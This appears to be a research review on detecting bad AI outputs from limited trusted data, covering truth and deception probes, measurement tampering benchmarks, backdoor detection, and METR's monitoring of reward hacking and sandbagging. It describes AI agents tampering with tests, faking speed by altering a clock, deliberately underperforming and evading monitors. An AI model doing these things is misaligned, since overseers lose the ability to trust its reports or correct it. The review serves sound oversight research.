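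People choose a trusted set by what they can check, so it matters whether the examples they find easy are also easy for the model. If the two kinds of difficulty are nearly unrelated, some short programs that people find easy will be hard for the model. The trusted set then covers much of the model's range of difficulty, unlike a single bin in the experiments above. Kordi and colleagues suggest that this overlap made earlier studies too optimistic about generalization. The overlap is partly good news for oversight, since a trusted set chosen by people would have it too.

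The low correlation also means that engineers cannot use program length or checking time to estimate the gap in difficulty a detector must generalize across. They cannot use the Rasch model on the long programs either, because fitting it requires knowing which answers are correct. A trusted set that spans the range of difficulty for the model may still lack the features that make the other programs hard for people, such as interactions between distant parts of the code.

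### Probes for truth

Work on probes tests whether a model's activations contain a single "truth" signal that works for both easy and hard statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained linear probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements, pairs of facts, counting and arithmetic. The paper defined difficulty as the number of operations needed to check a statement. Performance fell significantly after only a few operations were added.

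In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes were nearly perfect on the simple statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detects only whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well. An engineer could not have chosen between the early and middle layers by testing on held-back simple statements, because probes from both did equally well on them.

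*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization, which is a low standard for a detector. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports poor transfer between question-answering tasks.

Probes can fail to transfer in larger models too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Training on all the types together gave high performance on every dataset. The activations therefore contain a direction that works for all of them, but labels from one type were not enough to find it.

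Greater length alone may make a problem only mildly harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most methods of training on simple planning problems also improved results on more complex ones of the same form. Transfer to problems expressed in a different form was close to zero or negative. By analogy, a detector trained on short programs might work on longer programs of a familiar kind but fail on an unfamiliar kind of bug.

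### Features that compete with the truth

Canavan and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around conditions they expect in real oversight. Each method could use an unlabelled hard dataset, a labelled easy dataset, and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with no further training. The easy dataset contained statements about which of two numbers is larger. The easy-to-hard method trained a linear probe on these statements and applied it directly to the hard cases. Other methods, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), used no correct labels. Another used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations for opposite answers differed most. The experiments also included prompting methods, one of which repeatedly reused the model's own answers as examples.

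The first challenge was a salient feature, one that stands out more to the model than the truth does. Each GSM8K problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to pick the correct one. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer from one randomly chosen solution. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution generally changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

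Following the professor gives the right answer half the time. If a method that is normally right on 80% of problems follows the professor on a third of them, its accuracy falls to about 70%. Accuracy would fall further if the cue favoured wrong answers. In the running example, persuasive code comments could have this effect if they were more common in broken programs than in working ones.

In another test, the methods classified political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. When the task was to identify sexually explicit news comments, the labels from almost every method matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The wording of the question did little to direct the methods towards the intended feature.

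Comparisons of numbers contain no professors, political opinions or insults, so their labels cannot rule out that a probe trained on them relies on any of these features. This is an example of the argument that trusted data cannot determine what a detector learns. A trusted set can help against a known cue if it contains examples where the cue points to the wrong label.

### Rare attacks and unanswerable questions

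The second challenge was class imbalance. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, and the malicious sequences downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. The imbalance did not affect this probe because it does not use the unlabelled set. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. With a balanced training set, CCS reached 0.75 on the smaller model.

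The score of 0.87 is striking evidence for easy-to-hard generalization, since comparing numbers has little to do with computer security. However, a weaker AI model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the malicious ones. Differences in style between the two models could have made the sequences easier to separate.

Imbalanced training data did not always reduce performance. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did at least as well when all the training solutions were incorrect as when half were, but significantly worse when all were correct. The all-correct case is closer to oversight, where most of the available outputs are usually good.

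The third challenge was to express doubt about questions with no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method should give the solutions very high or very low scores and keep the value judgements in between. Their measure of relative confidence is

R = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

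where Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores on GSM8K and on the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. R is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. If the averages are equal but the variance on GSM8K is four times as large, R is 80%.

Every method using no labels or only easy ones stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Most were therefore about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. CCS instead failed by giving the two datasets different average scores. These results weaken the case for letting a detector abstain when its confidence is low. If its confidence does not separate answerable from unanswerable cases, an engineer who sends only low-confidence cases to experts will miss many that the detector cannot classify reliably.

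Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained a probe on the easy labels and the CCS loss at the same time. They hoped the unlabelled hard cases would reveal which features matter for those cases, and the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones. Second, they combined up to 256 probes, weighting each either by its agreement with the rest or by its AUROC on the easy dataset. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither was reliable across all three challenges.

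The experiments were demanding in one way, because number comparisons differ from the hard tasks much more than short programs differ from long ones. Adding other simple datasets made little difference in preliminary tests, but none of the main experiments used an easy version of the hard task. The experiments were lenient in another way, because Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose the layer for the probes and to decide which direction meant "true" for the label-free probes.

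### What could explain the disagreement

Model size does not seem to explain why Hase et al. and Kordi et al. reached such different conclusions. Hase et al. found an SGR near 100% on MMLU for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, while Kordi et al. found limited generalization throughout an overlapping range of sizes. Size may still matter when the easy and hard tasks have little in common, as the results on computer commands suggest.

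A more likely explanation is how difficulty is defined. When people choose an easy set, its examples vary in difficulty for the model, while a single bin contains only one level of difficulty. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) gives some support for this from a different kind of training, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's answers. Students that practised only on very easy or very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than those that practised on a diverse mixture. A trusted set should therefore probably include the hardest cases that its checkers can still judge, even if each takes far longer to label.

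All of these studies needed correct labels for their hard test cases, so none of them covers cases that no expert can judge, a limit Hase and colleagues acknowledge. Within that limit, one experiment could separate the competing explanations. Researchers would take code submissions with known correct labels and measure each one's difficulty for people, by how long experts need to check it, and for language models, by how often they judge it correctly. They would then train the same type of detector separately on three trusted sets of equal size: one that is easy for people but varied for models, one that is easy for models but varied for people, and a random sample. They would test each detector on submissions that are hard for people, grouped by difficulty for models and by whether a prominent cue, such as a passing test result, agrees with the correct label.

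If difficulty for models is what matters, detectors trained on the first set should do about as well as those trained on the random sample, and detectors trained on the second should fail on programs that models find hard. If programs that are hard for people contain something new, detectors trained on the first set should do worse than those trained on the random sample, even when difficulty for models is the same. If competing features are the main problem, detectors trained on either easy set should fail mostly where the cue and the truth disagree, at every level of difficulty.

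## Can untrusted data show where the measurements fail?

Training a detector only on short programs leaves out the test results for the 100,000 long ones, which may hold useful information even though some are wrong. When a submission's measurements contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. A detector might learn from these failures to recognise others in which all the measurements agree on the wrong answer.

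Roger and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark to test methods of this kind on measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a failure looks like a success. For example, a coding system might force its unit tests to pass instead of completing the task. In the benchmark's trusted set, every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted data include fake positives as well as real positives, in which all the measurements correctly indicate success. The methods can use the measurements for every example, but not the true labels of the untrusted examples.

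### The four datasets

- **Diamond in a vault** consists of Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the maximum shine of the contents, their maximum hardness, and whether the vault's text description includes the word "Diamond". The name comes from the thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.
- **Generated stories** contains stories by GPT-4 about AI systems with profit targets. GPT-4 also predicted what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records.
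- **Text properties** pairs a text with a list of conditions and the edits that each condition triggers. The task is to determine whether the text meets the last condition. The measurements check the edited text for the three changes that this condition would cause, but other conditions can cause similar changes.
- **Function correctness** is close to the running example. Each case contains a task description, a program and between five and ten test cases, and the measurements are the test results.

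The table gives the composition of the training data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Real positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | 20% | 8% | 32% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 20% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 36% |

Most of the remaining examples have at least one negative measurement. For the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for the protector's and robber's actions. The trusted programs use only the easy templates, which never produce a fake positive. Roger and colleagues also made eight versions of this dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard actions.

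One fake positive works like this:

1. The protector changes the shine measurement so that it always returns 5, the value for a diamond.
2. It puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list.
3. It changes the vault's text description so that it always mentions a diamond.
4. The robber removes the last item in the list, which is the diamond.

All three measurements still indicate a diamond. Without step 2, the vault would be empty and the hardness check would fail while the other two passed. In a real positive from the same dataset, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass after the diamond, and the robber takes the glass. The robber's command is identical in both programs, so a detector has to work out what the command removes.

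### The techniques and their assumptions

The first of two simple baselines fine-tunes a model on the trusted set alone. It works only if the truth is easier to compute than the combined measurements. The second fine-tunes a model on all the data to predict each measurement and whether all of them will be positive. It can separate real from fake positives only if the model is less confident when tampering has occurred.

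Most of the other techniques start from this second model and fit a linear probe to its activations. They assume that the model represents the truth internally, because it needs the truth to predict the measurements. To predict what a program will print, for instance, a model probably has to track where the diamond is. But the activations also represent the combined measurement result, which matches the truth on the trusted set. Fitting a new probe to the trusted labels, as in last-layer retraining, may therefore find the measurement result instead of the truth.

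Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with inconsistent measurements, and leaves out all other untrusted examples. In the diamond dataset, the training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 3,000 inconsistent ones. The assumption is that complete tampering looks like partial tampering in the activations. The probe may learn to detect hard programs instead, because only the untrusted ones use the hard templates. It would then give high suspicion scores to real positives too.

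Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish the trusted positives from all the untrusted positives, real and fake. In the diamond dataset, 80% of the untrusted positives are real. The technique therefore relies on fake positives differing more from the trusted examples than real positives do, so that the probe gives them a higher probability of being untrusted.

Probing after concept erasure (PACE) tries to prevent a probe from using the measurement result. Let d be the average activation for untrusted examples with all measurements positive, minus the average for the other untrusted examples, rescaled to length 1. PACE replaces each activation a with

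a − (a·d)d,

which removes the part of a that points along d. If d = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). PACE then fits a probe to the trusted labels using what is left. It can succeed only if the truth also affects the activations in some other direction.

Exclusion fine-tuning trains the whole network on the individual measurements of every example, but withholds the combined result for untrusted examples in which all measurements were positive, since some of these are fake. The network has to work out the combined result for such cases from what it learned on the others. The technique is meant to make the network rely on a shared internal variable, such as "the diamond is there", but this is probably not why it works when it does. On the diamonds it had an AUROC of 0.89, and training only on the combined result, with the same examples withheld, gave 0.90.

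### Results on the four datasets

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamonds: these two probes for tampering, PACE, and exclusion fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that all four did. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.95 on the diamonds in 2023.

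The technique also worked on forms of tampering that were absent from its training data. It did about as well on programs that used only the hard actions left out of training, although the same people had written both groups of actions. The choice of threshold also worked well. Roger and colleagues modelled the scores of all the positive examples as a mixture of two bell curves, one for real and one for fake, and chose a threshold meant to miss 5% of the fake positives. The two best techniques missed 3.8% and 3.5%. Other datasets might have several groups of real or fake positives, in which case two curves would not be enough.

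Their test set was easier because it excluded programs in which somebody had tampered with a measurement but the diamond was still in the vault. A detector of tampering would therefore do as well as a detector of missing diamonds. Roger and colleagues accept this because either detector would remove an AI system's incentive to tamper.

Probing for evidence of tampering again did best on the stories. Dirtiness probing and PACE also beat the baselines, while exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. A probe trained on the true labels was nearly perfect, so the information was present in the activations. But probes trained on the trusted labels scored below chance, as an earlier section reported, perhaps because of how the trusted stories were written.

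The trusted stories were in very simple English and involved no deception. In such stories, a detailed and competent plan might be a good sign that the system will meet its target. One fake positive describes an elaborate plan with a forged bank website and invented customers, each with a synthetic voice, while one real positive describes a vague plan to patent inventions after further market research. A probe that had learned to recognise detailed plans would rank the fake positive above the real one. This is only a possible explanation, because Roger and colleagues do not identify the feature responsible. Dirtiness probing and probing for evidence of tampering both solved the task on an easier version of the dataset, in which the systems rarely made their profits by hacking.

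The same two techniques beat the baselines on the text properties but remained well below the ceiling set by the true labels. No technique beat the baselines on function correctness, partly because the model could not predict the test results well, even though the input included the test cases. Its AUROC for predicting whether all tests would pass was 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the equivalent prediction on the diamonds. A model that cannot predict well which tests a program will pass may not have determined whether the program is correct.

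### When contradictory measurements give tampering away

Roger and colleagues offer another explanation. If an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, the diamond is gone and all three measurements are negative, but a failed attempt to tamper may make two measurements positive and leave the third negative. Contradictory measurements are therefore strong evidence of tampering in the diamond dataset and, with few exceptions, in the stories.

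A program that passes seven tests out of ten usually has an ordinary bug, so mixed test results are not evidence of tampering in code. Programs with mixed results make up 45% of the untrusted functions. A probe trained on them learns to recognise common mistakes, which may be very different from the rare mistakes that every test misses. Contradictions in the text properties can also arise by chance.

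This limits what the technique could do in the running example, where most of the 12,000 fake positives are probably honest mistakes. It would be more useful if an AI system wrote the programs and sometimes interfered with the tests. The technique would then need different kinds of measurements of the outcome, perhaps a test suite, a record of what the program did and a check for changes to the test files. An ordinary bug would rarely make these disagree, but a clumsy attempt at interference often would.

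A more skilled system leaves less evidence of tampering. Suppose a system tries to fool three measurements and has an independent 80% chance of fooling each one. It fools all three 51% of the time (0.8³), and the measurements contradict each other 48% of the time. If its chance of fooling each one rises to 99%, it fools all three 97% of the time, and the measurements contradict each other only 3% of the time. Some forms of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. If outsiders tamper too, the probe cannot distinguish an AI system that stopped them from one that let them succeed.

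A probe can also fail if the model itself predicts whether anyone will notice the tampering. Roger and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to each story that stated whether the auditor would find evidence. The probe then failed, presumably because it had learned to detect "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "tampering occurred". A probe that learns this misses fake positives, where tampering occurred but the auditor finds nothing. Some versions that trained a whole network from scratch instead of a probe still reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95.

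*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to be possible than training strong models on weak labels in general, because several measurements give engineers more to work with than a single faulty label. A solution to the general problem would be more valuable, however.

### Doing without the untrusted measurements

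Daniels and colleagues tested whether the untrusted measurements were necessary at all. Their method, ACE, uses only the trusted labels and the unlabelled inputs from the untrusted data. Like DivDis, it trains two heads to fit the trusted labels, but it makes them disagree only where they already disagree most:

1. For each untrusted case, compute p₁(no) × p₂(yes), the probability that the first head answers "no" and the second "yes".
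2. Select the cases with the highest values. The engineer chooses how many by assuming a minimum share of disagreements, such as 10%.
3. Train both heads to be more confident in these opposite answers, and leave the other cases alone.

The first head should then learn to detect the diamond, and the second should learn to predict the measurements. The heads disagree in only one direction because a fake positive has good measurements and a bad outcome.

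On the diamonds, ACE and probing for evidence of tampering had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other. On the stories, ACE did worse than that technique but much better than the baselines, and it beat DivDis on both datasets. The diamond result weakens the case that contradictory measurements are needed, because the inputs alone were almost as useful. ACE could also work when a system tampers too skilfully to leave contradictions. However, Daniels and colleagues assumed a minimum disagreement share of 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. An engineer would not know the true share, and ACE does poorly if the assumed minimum is above it.

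When Daniels and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, probing for evidence of tampering had AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, up from 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that the random starting weights and the order of the training data caused the difference. If so, a single run on the stories is weak evidence about which technique is better.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

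Fake positives may also differ from real ones in why the measurements agree. When the diamond is in the vault, its presence explains all three measurements, whereas the fake positive above resulted from three separate manipulations. A model that predicts the measurements may likewise use one shared calculation for real positives and several unrelated ones for fakes.

Roger and colleagues imagine a helper who understands how the model works on trusted examples but knows nothing else. The helper examines how the model predicted the first measurement and then guesses the other two. For a real positive, the helper recognises the step that detects a diamond and guesses correctly. For a fake positive, the helper does not recognise the calculation and cannot predict the other measurements.

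Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to any output of a model. It tests whether the output came from the same internal process that produces the model's outputs on trusted examples. In the running example, engineers could apply it to a model that predicts test results. When the model predicts that a long program will pass, they could check whether it used the same process as when it predicts a pass for short programs that work.

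Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a way to measure this without interpreting the model's activations. If two inputs depend on the same parts of a network, small changes to its weights should affect the model's answers to both in similar ways. Their method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and make many small, partly random changes, using some of the trusted data to keep the model working. This gives a series of slightly different models, w₁ to w_T.
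2. For each model in the series, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input x. The "correct" label for x is the original model's own answer ŷ, so no true label is necessary.
3. Compute the correlation between the series of losses for x and the series for each trusted example z_i.
4. Combine these correlations into one score. A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the output.

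With the simplest way of combining them, the score for n trusted examples is

S(x) = (1/n) Σ Corr[ℓ(z_i; w_t), ℓ(x, ŷ; w_t)],

where ℓ is the loss and each correlation runs over the T models. Suppose that the losses on a trusted example are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for four models. An input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of zero.

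There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work for hidden behaviour. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages performance on the trusted examples, while changing them in other directions barely affects it. A hidden behaviour that leaves normal performance intact should depend mainly on the second kind of direction. To a first approximation, the covariance between two losses is gᵀΣg′, where g and g′ are their gradients and Σ describes how far the weights move in each direction. If one gradient lies entirely along the first kind of direction and the other entirely along the second, the covariance is zero. The separation is never complete in practice, and Keenan and colleagues checked this explanation only in a small network trained on shrunken images of digits.

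### Backdoors and contaminated trusted sets

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They scored defences of image classifiers by

(reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a decrease counts as positive and an increase as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version of their method that judged each image separately averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59. For their own method and the two other detectors of suspicious inputs, they chose the threshold that gave the highest score, which an engineer without labelled attacks could not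 do.

Functional attribution also did well on language models. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to reply with hostility whenever the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. Functional attribution detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based methods reached 0.761. They also trained another model so that its activations for triggered and ordinary prompts looked alike. On that model, one activation-based method fell to 0.660 and the best reached 0.910, while functional attribution had a perfect score. The training was meant to defeat a detector that reads activations, so this result does not show how functional attribution would perform against a model trained to evade it.

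The trusted set defines what counts as normal, so Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of contaminating it. They compared two methods, average correlation and class clustering. Class clustering averages the correlations within each class of trusted images and keeps the highest average. The table gives the AUROC for a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Contaminated share of the trusted set | Average correlation | Class clustering |
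|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

A different trigger did almost no harm because it activates a different process and so does not make the attack look normal. Class clustering was better with a clean trusted set but worse with 5% contamination, probably because the model assigns all images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. If the method groups images by the model's answers, 125 contaminated images among 2,500 could make up about a third of that class, and the highest class average would then come from the attack. The same images would count for only 5% of the average over all trusted images.

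For code, this suggests that hand checkers' mistakes matter most when they match the failures that the detector is supposed to find. If checkers regularly miss one kind of bug, the trusted set will make programs with that bug look normal. Other mistakes may matter much less.

### Unfamiliar cases that are harmless

An anomaly detector alone cannot show whether an unusual process is bad. Roger and colleagues point out that real positives in the untrusted data also lie outside the trusted distribution, and that a good tampering detector should not flag them. Keenan and colleagues tested a slightly modified version of their method on unfamiliar images that were not attacks. It separated them from ordinary CIFAR-10 images with AUROCs of about 0.87 for similar kinds of image and 0.90 for very different ones. If long programs that work are as unfamiliar to the model as those images, the short trusted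 programs will not explain them either, and the method will flag them along with the broken ones.

Experiments with "quirky" language models come closer to this question. Mallen and other researchers at EleutherAI released these models in 2024. One group of models judges whether additions are correct, using a rule that depends on a name in the prompt. For "Alice", the model applies ordinary arithmetic. For "Bob", it adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. The model answers "True" or "False" in both cases, so its outputs alone do not show which rule it used.

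Keenan and colleagues used only Alice's cases as the trusted set and distinguished Bob's cases from hers perfectly. They used a version of the method that compares all the test cases with one another, and they counted only cases in which the model followed the intended rule. The sums were equally difficult in both sets, so the experiment did not test whether easy trusted cases could explain hard ones. A simple search for the name "Bob" would also have achieved the same result. Researchers could add a third name for which the model uses Alice's arithmetic, to show that the method responds to the rule and not to the name. A good detector should treat that third name as normal.

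The method is also slow. On one H100 GPU, a fast AI processor, it took about 12 seconds per case with Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations. At that rate, checking the 60,000 long submissions that passed their tests would take more than eight days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only on the cases it flags, but this would miss any attack that the faster detector doesn't flag.

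### Artificial data and systems that try to evade detection

The best results come from the most artificial data. Roger and colleagues rate the diamond dataset as their least realistic, because programs built from templates may contain patterns that real code lacks. In one test, they replaced Python's keywords and the common words in the templates with arbitrary letters. The techniques did about as well as before, which suggests that the model was relying more on patterns specific to the dataset than on its knowledge of Python. Function correctness, the most realistic of the four datasets, was the only one on which no technique helped. Backdoors are artificial in another way, because an attacker adds them to an otherwise normal model. A system that learned to tamper during ordinary training might use many of the same internal processes for tampering as for honest work.

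None of the tampering in the benchmark came from an AI system that had learned to avoid a detector. Roger and colleagues fixed the datasets in advance, and they recommend testing the techniques on systems trained with an incentive to evade them. Such training could remove the evidence that the best technique needs, because a system penalised for contradictory measurements would learn to fool either all of them or none. To replace this evidence, they suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or engineers could train a copy of the system with a smaller penalty for contradictions and run it somewhere safe. Both would give the probe contradictions, but clumsy tampering by people or a copy might not resemble that of a system that had learned to avoid detection.

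## What does an unrepresentative trusted set do to the oversight of model outputs?

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of the bad outputs that people could check and label, and 40% of the bad outputs that they could not. If 70% of all bad outputs are uncheckable, the detector's recall is

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 40% = 56.5%.

An engineer who tests the detector on held-back trusted examples will still measure 95%, because every one of those examples is checkable.

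The same mistake affects any estimate of how many bad outputs the detector misses. Suppose it flags 565 of 1,000 bad outputs. The engineer divides 565 by 0.95 and estimates that there were about 595 bad outputs, of which about 30 escaped. In fact 435 escaped, including 420 uncheckable ones. Collecting more checkable examples would hardly help, because even catching every checkable case would raise overall recall only from 56.5% to 58%. Raising recall on uncheckable outputs from 40% to 50% would add seven percentage points to overall recall.

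Engineers can rarely measure the 40%. If they know only that 70% of bad outputs are uncheckable, the true recall could be anywhere between 28.5% and 98.5%. Researchers try to find out where real detectors fall in that range by testing them on labelled cases unlike the training cases.

### Staged and natural misbehaviour

Confirmed examples of AI systems misbehaving on their own are rare, so researchers often create examples by instructing models to misbehave. METR's MALT dataset (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) includes both kinds among its 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. The labels mainly concern reward hacking, where an agent gets around a task's constraints instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms.

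| Type of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural reward hacking | 103 |
| Natural, agent gave up early | 32 |
| Natural, other behaviour of interest | 49 |
| Staged, mostly sandbagging | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by people | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not checked | 8,229 |

A few transcripts have more than one label. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found no examples of most types, including the most severe, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the staged transcripts easy to spot. METR used another model to edit out the mentions, and put the reasoning from natural transcripts through the same step so that signs of editing could not distinguish the two groups.

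METR then tested language models as monitors. Each monitor read a transcript in pieces and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best AUROCs were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, which METR estimates its staff can handle, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The monitors had no training on MALT, so they cannot have memorised its peculiarities. But the 78% figure is for models told to sandbag, which METR says is often obvious, and a model with its own reasons to underperform might be subtler.

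METR deliberately introduced one shift by rewriting the agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, in several languages or full of digressions, and the monitors' performance hardly changed. This shows that monitors can follow strange text, but it is weaker evidence about concealment, because the agents themselves were not using the rewrites to hide anything.

### How cases get into the trusted set

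METR found the natural reward hacking by looking for implausible scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and running automated classifiers. People then reviewed every case. All three searches would probably have missed an agent that cheated but got an ordinary score and used none of these words. The 87% is therefore recall among cheats that such searches can find, and recall among all cheats may be lower.

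Even some obvious cheats got past the monitors. In one run, the agent had to make a program faster, but it altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, a model called o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 and described its changes as "valid algorithmic optimizations".

A detector can distort its own trusted set in the same way. In the opening example, it flags 285 of the 300 checkable bad outputs. If engineers add only flagged outputs that are confirmed to be bad, the trusted set will gain neither the 15 that the detector missed nor any uncheckable outputs. The detector's recall on the new examples would be 100%, because it flagged all of them.

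People also tend to label what they can read in a reasonable time. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper about reading models' written reasoning, warns that checking agents by hand is unlikely to scale as their outputs grow more complex. METR also points out that skilled sandbagging could look exactly like the work of a weaker model, in which case even a careful reviewer with a single transcript would label the run "benign".

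The examples also go out of date. All the staged sandbagging in MALT comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that METR chose partly because it followed instructions to sandbag more reliably than the alternatives. Newer models may provide far fewer natural examples. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time on a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Several models from other companies had rates above 10%. At these rates, an engineer would need about 12,500 runs of Astra or 2,400 runs of Fable 5.2 to collect 100 examples. Fewer than 1,000 runs would be enough with one of the models above 10%, but its cheats might not resemble Astra's.

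With so few bad examples, even a representative test is imprecise. A recall of 87% on 103 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The proportion of bad cases in the test also affects how useful the detector appears. MALT has 103 cases of reward hacking and 1,014 checked benign runs, so with a recall of 87% and a false alarm rate of 5%, 64% of the detector's flags would be correct. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of its runs, 12% of the flags would be correct at the same two rates. METR warns that the frequencies in its dataset are weak evidence of how common these behaviours are.

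### Harmful requests from a new source

A trusted set can consist of many datasets and still be too narrow. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts and trained probes on the activations of four language models to tell the two apart. Fomin compared standard cross-validation, in which the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which a probe trains on 17 datasets and classifies prompts from the eighteenth.

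Standard cross-validation gave AUROCs 0.080 to 0.165 higher, depending on the language model. For individual datasets, the difference in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points. Some new sources therefore reduced accuracy very little, but a developer would not know in advance how much the next one would reduce it.

The probes seem to have partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. If a dataset contains mostly attacks, recognising the dataset works nearly as well as recognising an attack, but not for prompts from other sources. Fomin split the activations into separate features and found that 28% to 44% of the most important ones were shortcuts.

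Fomin also tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the activation directions that identified the dataset, but none closed the gap. The directions that identify the dataset partly overlap with those that indicate harm, so removing them probably removes some useful information about harm too.

### Deception probes

A deception probe uses a model's activations to judge whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers usually train it on lies they have asked the model to tell. *Rift* (2026) used this approach with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gave honest and false answers about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. The paper reports that a probe trained on one subject separated the lies from the honest answers in the other two without error.

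Holding back a subject tests only whether the probe generalises across subjects. The lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template instead of deception. *Rift* acknowledges this and suggests a stricter test, training the probe on one format of deception and testing it on another.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examined eight earlier probes using models that played characters who contradict the facts. It argues that the composition of a probe's training data determines how well the probe separates the intended concept from others. One of the eight was trained on bare factual statements and can perform poorly on conversations. Others effectively detect lies, although their developers present them as deception probes. The distinction matters in role-play, where a model may say something false at the user's request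 without misleading anyone.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026). Under standard training, probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile and seemed to get worse as the models got larger, which would make them less reliable for overseeing advanced systems. Kumar then added deceptive text in varied styles to the training data. On styles the probes had not seen, their average AUROC was between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the fragility and the apparent effect of size.

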